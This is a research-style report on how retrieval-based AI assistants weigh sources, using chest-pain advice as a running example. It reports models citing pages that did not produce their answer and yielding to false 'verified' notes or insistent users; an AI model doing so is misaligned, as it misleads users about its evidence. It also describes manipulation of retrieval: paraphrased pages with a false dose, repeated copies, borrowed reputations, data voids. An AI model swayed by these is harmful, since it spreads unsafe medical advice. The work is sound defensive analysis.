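The feature is based on the assumption that a document similar to reliable ones is more likely to be sound. Someone could exploit this by having an AI system paraphrase three government pages and insert a false dose. If the result has a similarity of 0.9 to each page, its prior rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.10 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.543, above the starting value for a blog. The feature had only a marginal effect in the experiment, so there is little reason to accept the risk.

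Updating the priors after each question raised the prior for government sources from 0.90 to 0.995, but the updates relied on correct relevance labels as feedback. A live service has no such labels, and if it learned from clicks instead, it could reward popularity.

### Raising the weight for high-stakes questions

A single value of w can't suit questions about both chest pain and washing jeans. A builder could use 0.05 for everyday questions and 0.3 for YMYL ones. At 0.3, the guideline scores 0.803, the shop 0.634 and the visiting hours 0.565, which is the right order. Setting a minimum relevance, such as 0.6, would remove the visiting hours before the weighting and make a higher w safer.

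The builder then needs a way to recognise high-stakes questions. A good starting point is Google's test for raters, which asks whether a careful person would seek out experts. A language model could apply this test to each message. Missing a high-stakes question is much worse than flagging an ordinary one. Treating a question about jeans as high-stakes gives the user a slightly less interesting source, but treating "Dad's chest has felt tight since lunch" as small talk puts the shop's article first in a possible emergency.

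A higher w also gives mistakes in the ratings more influence. If a model mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, its rating would barely affect the ranking when w is 0.05, but could push the foundation off the list when w is 0.3. A higher w hurts small sites too. A new clinic with a relevance of 0.90 and a middling reliability of 0.50 would rank well ahead of the guideline when w is 0.05, but just behind it, with a score of 0.780, when w is 0.3. This seems acceptable for emergency advice, since the model would still receive the clinic's page in second place.

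Weighting by reliability does very little when two good sources disagree. Suppose the HSE's outdated page has a relevance of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.94, and the NHS's current page has 0.78 and 0.95. The NHS page wouldn't rank above the HSE page until w, the weight on reliability, reached 0.67. No sensible w is that high, so the builder needs a separate term for the review date to correct the 15-minute rule.

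The right weight also depends on what the person wants to know. "What does recovery from a heart attack feel like?" is a health question, but a patients' forum may answer it better than a guideline. If the forum has separate scores for experiences and for treatment, the system can choose between them when it receives the question.

### Allowed domains

Developers can exclude weak sources instead of lowering their scores, and several companies' search tools have a setting for this. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a list of up to 100 allowed domains. Without a list, the tool applies no domain filter. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts either a list of domains to allow or a list to block. Microsoft's *Web search* also includes domain filtering, and the model determines whether a question needs a search.

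A hundred domains would probably be enough for a cardiology assistant but not for a general one. At any one time, a developer could use only a small part of a large set of ratings, such as Science Feedback's. A general assistant would have to identify a question's topic before loading the list for that topic, which brings back the problem of classifying questions.

Filtering by domain is also imprecise. Anthropic's tool includes subdomains, so a builder who allowed nhs.uk would also admit the hospital trust sites under that address, including WWL's, which reprints the 15-minute rule. OpenAI's tool has an option to search saved web content instead of the live internet. This might be faster or more predictable, but it could return an old copy of medical advice that the publisher has since corrected.

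Filters may also fail. On OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* that, in a single setup, blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, or about 6%. Builders can easily check the returned addresses in their own code, and a medical service should do so even if the tool's documentation says that blocked domains are excluded.

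Asking a model to use trusted domains is much weaker than applying a filter. In the Icelandic study, Einarsson and colleagues had the same Gemini model answer 287 questions with and without a list of trusted domains. The list had a small effect, and even with it, about four in five citations went to domains not on the list. The model could still write any query and cite any page that the search returned.

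Other details of the setup seem to have mattered more than the list. RÚV, the broadcaster the service had never cited, received 50 citations in each version of this experiment. The experiment ran a few days apart from the others and required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. Einarsson and colleagues can't say which of these differences explains the change. Builders should test the exact configuration people will use, because a favourable result with a slightly different one may not carry over.

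Readers can also choose which news outlets they prefer. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*, reports that Google is expanding the link carousels that highlight a reader's Preferred Sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews. The model may not have relied on those outlets when it wrote the response.

### Curated collections and the cost of trust

A curated collection restricts sources more tightly than a domain list, because someone has approved each article in it. The Icelandic service's archive had about 670 such articles. Einarsson and colleagues compared answers based on this archive with answers from open web searches for the same questions.

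| Experts' judgement | Curated archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those that do: publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Of those that do: relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Of those that do: factually accurate | 89% | 85% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage. Experts reviewed both versions' responses to 179 questions. The web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, and the archive version answered eight that the web version did not. In 87% of its failures, the archive version returned a message that the material was insufficient. When the archive did cover a question, its answers were at least as good as those from the web, though the difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable. This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the archive may have covered the easier questions.

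The reviewers flagged a source in only 6% of the archive answers, but this rate is not comparable with the rate for web answers. Editors had already vetted the archive articles, so reviewers could flag them only for being out of date, while they could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs, and usually only one of them judged each answer.

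The reviewers' most common complaints about web sources were that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported a primary source second-hand. They flagged Vísir, a mainstream news site, eight times. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public. Putting Vísir on an allowed list would let in these pieces along with the newsroom's own work, but leaving it off would lose a news source that most Icelanders consider independent.

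A medical service should probably search a curated collection first and turn to a restricted set of websites when the collection has no answer. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a version of this for Iceland, in which the web search could also draw on the service's own archive. Soft weighting can then rank the results of the restricted search. Soft weighting alone would cover the most questions, but a bad page could still get through if it were relevant enough. An editor also needs to check the collection regularly. A service that relied on a collection built from the NHS's pages in 2020 and never updated would have given the 15-minute rule every time someone asked about chest pain, and nobody would have had reason to doubt the source.

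### Credibility without fixed ratings

For sites without a rating, a builder could use CrEst, which scores documents by how closely they agree with the other search results. Some of its features make it more robust than the earlier example of the outdated reprints suggests, but they don't solve the problem of copies.

A single embedding program may misjudge how similar two documents are, so Adila and colleagues use several, each of which produces its own set of scores. When they have no access to the model's internals, they prompt it once with each set and keep the answer that is closest to the other answers. When they do have access, they average the scores and use them to change the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the output:

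new attention = credibility × old attention × C

C is a constant that keeps the total attention the same. If two documents with credibility scores of 0.9 and 0.3 each started with half of the attention, they would end up with three-quarters and one-quarter of it. The model still reads the lower-scoring document, as it would with soft weighting in the search, but that document has less effect on the answer.

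The results varied a lot between models. On one set of trivia questions, adding the scores to the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemma 7B from 49% to 70%. On a harder set, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 48% with the attention method, and to 71% when the researchers also had the model reason about each document's relevance. The same combination lowered Gemma's accuracy on the trivia questions from 49% to 31%. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on a current model before relying on either method.

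In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind in 20% to 80% of the documents that contained it. Their prompting method held up better than the reasoning method alone. The web is a harder test because mistakes there are often copied. The calculation treats each document's distance from the truth as independent of the others', but the trust, the HSE and AXA Health did not arrive at the 15-minute rule independently.

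A builder could reduce this problem by grouping near-identical passages and giving each group one vote, or by comparing unrated pages only with pages that already have high ratings. Under the second approach, a new clinic whose advice matched several current guidelines would gain credibility, but ten supplement shops that agreed only with one another would not. This approach would need ratings for some sources, so it would lose part of CrEst's advantage of working without them.

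Embedding scores may also barely reflect the one disagreement that matters between the old and new versions of the NHS's page. Both versions are about the same symptoms and differ mainly in a few words about time, so an embedding program may give them nearly identical vectors.

### Pages written for AI systems to cite

Publishers have long tried to rise in search results, and many now want AI systems to cite them. Consultants sell help with this as answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation. In its guide for site owners, Google says many of the suggested tricks don't work on its search. It says publishers don't need to create special files for language models, cut pages into small pieces, or rewrite text for machines.

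Other techniques break Google's rules. For example, someone could guess the fan-out queries for chest pain and publish a separate page for each. Google treats this as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google's rules against bought links and pages that exist only to send visitors elsewhere also apply to attempts to get into AI responses.

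Google is more guarded about fake mentions, such as paid praise in forums and blogs. It says these aren't "as helpful as it might seem", because its AI features depend on ranking systems that favour good content and on other systems that block spam. This wording allows that fake mentions may have some effect, and Google has an interest in discouraging them.

A builder can use the weighted score to estimate how large w must be to protect against rewritten pages. If the supplement shop rewrote its article to match likely questions and raised its relevance from 0.82 to 0.95, the w needed to keep the guideline first would rise from 0.10 to 0.22. With a perfect relevance of 1.00, it would be 0.26. A weight of 0.3 would therefore keep the guideline first however relevant the article became, as long as the shop's reliability stayed at 0.20.

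Google advises honest publishers to offer a unique point of view and "non-commodity" content that goes beyond common knowledge. This advice suits reviews and home repairs, but not a question like when to call an ambulance. The best page on that question repeats what every competent authority says, and readers have reason to distrust an original answer.

### Borrowed reputations

A publisher with a low rating can try to use another publisher's higher rating. Google calls one form of this "site reputation abuse", in which a third party publishes content on a well-ranked site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. Google has enforced a policy against it since May 2024, according to PPC Land, and the European Commission has been investigating the policy since November 2025.

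Reliability weighting makes this kind of abuse more rewarding. Suppose the supplement shop pays to put its article on a newspaper's site with a reliability of 0.85. At a w of 0.3, the article's score rises from 0.634 to 0.829, ahead of the guideline's 0.803, although its text hasn't changed. Raising w to 0.4 would still leave the article ahead. The builder would need to know who wrote the article and score sponsored or contributed sections separately from the newsroom.

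Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found something similar when they labeled some misleading documents as coming from better sources. The priors suppressed these less well than misleading documents with correct labels. A real system should take the label from the address that the retrieval program fetched, never from a line in the document describing it as peer-reviewed.

### When no good source exists

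Some questions have few or no good sources. Google calls these gaps data voids and says it has limited how often AI Overviews appear for such searches. An assistant without that limit could do worse than a list of links, because it would turn the only available page into a confident answer.

People can fill a data void deliberately. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites in a third of the responses tested. The network publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, apparently so that machines will collect them. Follow-up research attributed the chatbots' citations of these sites more to a shortage of authoritative coverage on niche questions than to the volume of propaganda. Small languages are especially vulnerable because a question may have a good answer in English but none in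 Icelandic.

Ranking can't help when every candidate is unreliable. If the candidates for a question about a rare supplement have reliability scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, some page still comes first, and its position doesn't show the model that the page is bad. The builder needs to set a minimum reliability that doesn't depend on the other candidates, and the assistant needs to tell the user when no page meets it.

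A strict minimum would also have hidden the first accounts of long Covid. An assistant could have presented them as patient reports and added that no medical body had yet assessed them.

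## Testing deference when sources conflict

When an assistant retrieves both the NHS's current page on chest pain and an older page that still has the 15-minute rule, it has to follow one of them. Deference is its tendency to adopt what the more reliable source says when sources conflict. Builders can measure deference by changing only the name of a source.

### How the test works

To test how much the NHS's name affects a model's advice, a developer can write two short passages, one telling people with sudden chest pain to call an ambulance at once and the other telling them to wait 15 minutes. The model answers the same question three times, first with no sources named, then with the NHS's name on the first passage and a supplement shop's on the second, and finally with the names swapped. If "call at once" becomes more likely under the NHS's name and less likely under the shop's, the names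 must have caused the change, because the text of the passages stayed the same.

Models also tend to favour a passage because of its position, so the builder repeats each version with the passages in the opposite order and averages the results. A model that always followed the first passage, regardless of the source named, would then correctly show no source preference.

The format of the passages matters too. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of contradictory claims, each randomly converted to plain text, a table, a Wikipedia-style fact box or a knowledge graph, which lists facts as links between things. In a check of 5% of the converted claims, 98.7% still stated the same facts. Schuster and colleagues cite this work as evidence that format affects how models resolve conflicts. A builder who gave the model the NHS's advice as paragraphs and the shop's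 as a table could therefore mistake an effect of layout for an effect of reputation.

Invented facts are also a better subject for a first test than chest pain. Any model has learned something about chest pain in training, so its answer will depend partly on what it learned and not only on the source names.

### How much deference is right

A model that defers strongly to a source may be right to do so. When a question has two possible answers, probability can be used to judge how much deference is justified. A source that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of its answer, while one that is right 60% of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1. When several independent sources agree, their odds multiply.

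Suppose a health agency that is right 90% of the time disagrees with forum posts that are each right 60% of the time:

| Who disagrees with the agency | Odds for the agency against the posts | Chance that the agency is right |
|---|---|---|
| One post | 9 to 1.5 | 86% |
| Six copies of one post | 9 to 1.5 | 86% |
| Five independent posts | 9 to 7.6 | 54% |
| Six independent posts | 9 to 11.4 | 44% |

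Six independent posts outweigh the agency and five do not. Copies add nothing, because whoever copied a post did not check it.

The calculation assumes that both answers seemed equally likely at the start and that the percentages apply to this topic. It also depends on the number of possible answers. With four answers and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the agency is 27 times as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one, and a post is 4.5 times as likely. Three independent posts that agree are then enough to outweigh the agency, because people who are wrong for unrelated reasons rarely choose the same wrong answer.

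A model can go badly wrong by counting copies as independent sources, as the 15-minute rule shows. Suppose WWL, the HSE, AXA Health and the NHS are each right 90% of the time. If the three sites with the old rule were independent, their combined odds would be 729 to 1, against 9 to 1 for the NHS, and the model should follow them. But all three repeat the same old NHS text, so they should count as one source. The odds are then 9 to 1 on each side, and the newer review date can break the tie.

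*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that sound and helpful evidence raised confidence with every model and dataset it tested, so these models meet the yardstick's most basic requirement. A harder test is whether confidence rises by the right amount for each source.

### The test in "Whose Facts Win?"

Schuster and colleagues ran a large version of the conflict test on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models were released in 2024 and early 2025 and have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers invented 373 people, buildings, products and other subjects, so no model could know the answers. They then changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 conflicts. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other gives it as 14 August 1987.

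They invented the sources as well, so that the reputation or politics of a real newspaper couldn't affect the results. A conflict might set the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights against @AthleticStub3286. The model had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. Their measure is:

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them

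Suppose the registry's date is answer A. With no sources named, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.44 and "B" 0.36, with the rest going to other words. Scaled so that the two add up to 1, A gets 0.44 ÷ 0.80 = 0.55. Naming the sources raises this to 0.75, so the preference for the registry is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the registry's date might go from 0.45 to 0.61, a preference of 16 points. The average is 18. (These figures are invented.)

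The models largely agreed in ranking government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models preferred a claim with any named source, even a random username, to the same kind of claim marked "No source available".

The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, whereas Google tells its raters to ignore traffic when they judge reputation. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number. Academic titles had only a weak effect. A model that gives much more weight to follower counts than to academic titles would be easy to mislead about medicine.

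Ranking government sources first makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry exists to record. It would make less sense for a question that a specialist knows more about than an official. Schuster and colleagues accept that no single ranking suits every context, and their conflicts don't test whether models adjust their ranking to the topic.

The researchers then added a third option, "Can't be answered". With no sources named, this was the only sensible choice, because nothing favoured one date over the other. Yet eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59%. Naming the sources should have lowered these probabilities, but most hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 46% to 56%. A builder who wants an assistant to admit that it can't settle a conflict will probably have to train or instruct it to do so.

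### Copies that outweigh a government

The ranking broke down when the less credible claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues gave the models one table from a government body and set it against a social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
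| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

By the yardstick, a second user should make a small difference, and a second copy from the same user should make none. Two independent users who are each right 60% of the time give odds of 2.25 to 1, still far below the government's 9 to 1. But the models shifted by 30 points for a copy and by only 6 for another user, and with either pair of repeated tables, every model ended up preferring the social media claim. They were apparently responding to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it.

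An assistant is in the same situation when it retrieves the NHS's page along with two reprints of the old rule. Someone could exploit this by running a network of sites that repeat false claims.

Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflicts. Each conflict came in a plain version and a version with one table repeated. The training reduced this quantity:

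0.2 × (student on the plain version compared with teacher on the plain version) + 0.8 × (student on the repeated version compared with teacher on the plain version)

Each comparison measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are. The comparison weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer as though it had seen the repeated table only once, and the one weighted 0.2 keeps its other answers close to the teacher's. Another 200 training steps used only the comparison on plain versions, to preserve the original preferences.

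The researchers tested the student on new subjects and on government and social media sources, though the sources in training had been only newspapers and private individuals. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government claim conflicted with an unattributed one, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The ordinary preference for government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. When a government claim conflicted with one from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

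The original model's preference for government over social media was therefore tiny, and a small push reversed it. The remedy makes a model's preferences more stable but not more correct. A model that started out trusting the wrong sources would keep doing so, unlike one fine-tuned on credibility marks supplied by a developer. The training could also make the student ignore real corroboration. Six people who independently report the same side effect should outweigh one agency that is right 90% of the time, but Schuster and colleagues tested no more than two users, so it isn't clear whether six would change the student's answer.

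A builder could instead remove duplicates before the model reads them. This is simple when the tables are identical, but reprints on the web often differ in wording and layout.

### What convinced earlier models

Two years earlier, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found little sign that models weighed credibility. They used real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, a model read one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, in both orders, and had to answer yes or no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model chose that paragraph's answer.

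Relevance to the question had the most effect on a paragraph's win rate. Adding an opening sentence that stated the text was about the question raised the rate substantially, while adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a neutral tone made no difference or lowered it. These models could therefore favor a supplement shop's page that restates the user's question over a cardiologist's page that cites trials.

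The researchers did not show the models any web addresses or publication dates, so they tested signs of credibility in the writing, not the publisher's name. Their results are therefore compatible with the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. GPT-4 was a partial exception because, unlike those of Llama 2 and the other weaker models, its choices did not closely follow how similar a paragraph was to the question.

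Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on its own. These ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs the models sided with when sources conflicted. Schuster and colleagues found the same mismatch in some of the models they tested.

### When a respected name carries a false claim

A model shows authority bias, or too much deference, when a respected name leads it to accept a claim it should reject. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a particular person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's rank could make one version more persuasive than another.

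Across 11 models, suggestions attributed to higher-ranking people generally had more influence. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong suggestion from a first-year student lowered its score by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a physician lowered it by 35.6 points, to 18.7%. The model also became more confident when the physician misled it. A correct suggestion from a physician raised its score by 38.1 points, to 92.4%.

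These figures make it possible to work out when the deference pays off. If the physician is right 90% of the time and mistakes fall evenly across the questions, the model would score:

0.9 × 92.4% + 0.1 × 18.7% = 85.0%

That is far better than 54.3%, though slightly below the 90% it would get by always following the physician. Deference breaks even when the physician is right about 48% of the time. Strong deference to physicians therefore suits this model, even though it looks alarming in a test where the physician is always wrong. A model that already answered 95% of the questions correctly would have much less to gain from deferring.

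Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models. But they read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the models generate text, so the reasoning models apparently could not think through the question and notice the error. The result may not apply to an assistant that reasons before it answers.

Citations have a less predictable effect than people's ranks. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in 220,564 prompts, and a second model checked the answers for false statements. Adding either kind of citation raised the overall error rate in all seven models. The worst combination was a true claim with an invented citation, which raised the error rate by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for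 Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of this looks more like suspicion than deference. With an invented citation, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones, which is consistent with a doubtful citation making them more likely to reject any claim attached to it. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field from the claim. But rejecting a true claim because of a bad citation is still a mistake, and it could lead a model to reject a site's sound advice on chest pain because of one careless citation.

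The journal's prestige and the author's name made almost no difference. Models that respond to the words "board-certified physician" may therefore treat a leading cardiology journal and an obscure one alike. A builder who wants the model to use that difference will probably have to state it, for instance by adding a reliability rating to each document.

### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

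In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether language models accept medical falsehoods. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted the advice. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians.

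Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that when the question was neutrally worded, the study's 20 models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the falsehoods overall, while some models, such as Gemma 3 4B, accepted more than 60%. Larger models generally accepted fewer. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and models with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

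The hospital notes and Reddit posts contained different claims, so the results don't establish that models trust hospitals five times as much as Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) nevertheless attributes the difference to the source. One of the Reddit myths was that people should put garlic in the rectum, while a false recommendation in the notes was to avoid citrus before laboratory tests. Almost anyone would find the garlic claim easier to reject, and models may also have read articles debunking popular myths. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have had to put the same falsehood in both places.

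A cleaner comparison in the same study kept the claim the same and changed the argument for it. Models accepted a claim more often when told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when they were told that many people supported it. Models can therefore resist popularity when it is offered as an argument, even though the models in the repetition test were swayed when the same claim appeared twice. A safety test that included only open appeals to popularity would miss the effect of repetition, which is the more dangerous problem.

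### Documents against memory

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. The model's memory then counts as one more source. If it is right 80% of the time on similar questions, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, so the model should accept the claim of an agency whose odds are 9 to 1 but not that of a forum post whose odds are 1.5 to 1. Memory isn't always independent of the other sources, though. A model that learned the 15-minute rule from old copies of the NHS's page shouldn't count its memory as further support for a reprint of that page.

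Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight recent models on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a note attributing a different answer to "the verified source". The note made seven models abandon between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made no more errors with the note than without it. In the five open-weight models, a tentative suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most.

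The note named no publisher, and anyone can write "verified" on a web page. Google tells its raters to be sceptical of what sites claim about themselves, and builders should want their models to be sceptical too. A bare claim of verification should have odds close to 1 to 1, so these results show excessive deference more clearly than the physician experiment does. They also suggest a simple defence of removing such claims from retrieved text and having the search program supply its own information about the source.

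A test in which every source is wrong can reward a model for ignoring sources. Shin and colleagues avoid this by separately reporting accuracy on questions that the model can answer from memory when the documents don't help and accuracy on questions that only the documents can answer. A model that ignored all documents would do well on the first kind and fail the second. A builder could add respected and unknown names to both kinds of question to see whether the model relies on the names when they are useful and ignores them when they aren't.

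### A user who disagrees

Users put pressure on assistants too. Someone might read NHS advice and reply, "My uncle's a cardiologist and he says to give it 15 minutes." The uncle's opinion is some evidence, but the user adds none by repeating it three times. The user is the best available source on other matters, such as when the pain began and what it feels like.

Kumar and Chopra compared the effect of their "verified" note with that of a user who claimed to be an expert and was pretty sure of the same wrong answer. In most of the models, the user had less influence than the note. Training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever users say, may explain part of the difference. However, in dialogues where a user kept asserting a false premise, the five open-weight models eventually accepted it 25% to 58% of the time after first rejecting it.

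*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), cited by Schuster and colleagues, found that models favoured information from the user over a conflicting outside database. Kumar and Chopra's tests showed a weaker effect of users, but this need not contradict that finding, because each of their prompts contained either the source's note or the user's claim, never both. A builder who wants to know how a model weighs the cardiologist uncle against the NHS has to put both in the same conversation.

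Kumar and Chopra also looked for the two kinds of deference inside the models. They recorded the numbers a model computes while processing prompts with and without a source's endorsement, then took the average difference to get a direction in the model's internal state associated with source endorsements. They found a direction for user endorsements in the same way, then subtracted each direction in turn while the model was answering.

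In three open-weight models, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by 11 points at most. Training a model to disagree with users when they are wrong may therefore barely change its deference to sources. But the effects overlapped in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did.

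A similar intervention reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but had almost no effect on Gemma 4. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the treated models could still learn from correct sources, so the intervention may have made them defer too little. That would be a problem for an assistant that depends on retrieval for current medical advice.

### Whether a citation reflects influence

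An assistant may cite the NHS for an answer it took from somewhere else. The citation is correct if the page supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the page helped to produce the claim. According to Khurana and colleagues, Dassen and colleagues (2026) found that up to 57% of citations in retrieval systems were added after the model had settled on an answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how one model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

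The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. If both mentioned Uganda, the model was inclined to cite. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors, although it should have been if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. When the researchers amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promote citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with little effect on whether its answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

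When a question is about chest pain, almost every candidate page mentions it, so a model that cites by matching names could cite any of those pages, wherever its answer came from.

This evidence comes from a small 2024 model answering single-fact questions, many of which it could probably answer from memory. Larger models may cite differently. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that build on someone else's assistant usually don't have. Van Dort and Heuss argue that outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful, since a model can produce the same sentence from a document or from memory.

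Builders can check whether an assistant's answer came from the page it cites by editing that page. If the page says that Entebbe is the capital of Uganda and the assistant answers "Kampala" while citing it, the page did not supply the answer. A similar experiment in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* showed that OpenAI's search service was giving outdated answers. A medical service could run this check by changing the emergency number on a private copy of the NHS's page to an invented one and seeing which number the assistant gives.

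## Auditing the sources that live assistants use

People outside the company that built a live assistant can audit which publishers it cites, whether the cited pages support its claims, and whether its advice is right. They usually have only its answers and links to work from, whereas the builder can also change the documents the model is given and see how its answers change.

### Three separate measures

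Auditors should measure source quality, support and correctness separately. Source quality is the publisher's standing on the topic. A claim has support if the cited page says the same thing, and it is correct if it agrees with the best current evidence. These invented answers about sudden chest pain show how the measures can differ:

| Answer | Cited page | Source quality | Supported? | Correct? |
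|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance if the pain lasts more than 15 minutes | The HSE's outdated page | High | Yes | No |
| Call an ambulance at once | An anonymous blog that says so | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Call an ambulance at once | A hospital's page on visiting hours | High | No | Yes |

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a more basic check, whether the source exists, and notes that a displayed citation often shows only that it does.

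Google's reply to a Guardian investigation shows how easily people can confuse source quality with correctness. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving false and misleading health information. According to Sify, one summary about liver tests could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. Search Engine Journal reports that Google said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" but that, as far as it could tell, they linked to "well-known, reputable sources" and recommended expert advice. Google was defending the quality of its sources, but the Guardian's complaint was about correctness, and a summary can misstate what a good page says. Google also said that the vast majority of Overviews were factual and helpful. By January 11 it had removed some of the health summaries, including the one for "what is the normal range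 for liver blood tests" (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

The investigation found serious failures but couldn't show how common they were. That takes a systematic sample.

### How to run an audit

A company can sample its users' questions, but outsiders have to use trending searches, published test questions or questions they write themselves. Einarsson and colleagues, whose Icelandic service had not yet opened, grouped passages from the public debate by theme and had a model write questions for each group.

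The sample needs enough high-stakes questions to measure their error rate. If they make up 5% of what people ask, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50, so the auditor might instead draw 500 high-stakes questions and 500 everyday ones. Suppose 10% of the high-stakes answers and 4% of the everyday answers are wrong. The error rate in the sample is then 7%, but the rate for the assistant as a whole, weighted by what people ask, is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.3%. The auditor should report the 10% separately, because readers can't see it in the overall rate.

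For each answer, the auditor records the full text, every link, the product and model, the date, the country and the language. The auditor also saves the cited pages immediately, since they may change within hours. The links are an incomplete record of what the assistant read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages an assistant visits from those it cites.

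The auditor then scores each source, breaks the answer into claims, and compares each claim with the cited pages. A program can do most of this, but people should recheck a sample of its verdicts. Judging whether the claims are correct requires experts, or criteria that experts have written. Finally, the auditor scores the ordinary search results for the same question, collected at the same time and place. Whether the assistant's sources look better or worse than the search results can depend on how many results are included.

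### AI Overviews in spring 2026

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) carried out one of the largest audits of this kind. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected trending US searches in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser in Virginia. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries.

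To measure source quality, they used scores from 0 to 1 that Lin and colleagues had calculated for 11,520 sites by combining several sets of ratings. To measure support, they had the language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning break the Overviews into 98,020 single facts and compare each with the text of every page its Overview cited.

| | All topics | Health | Business and finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
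| Queries | 55,393 | 278 | 3,360 | 2,166 |
| Overviews | 7,583 | 74 | 880 | 162 |
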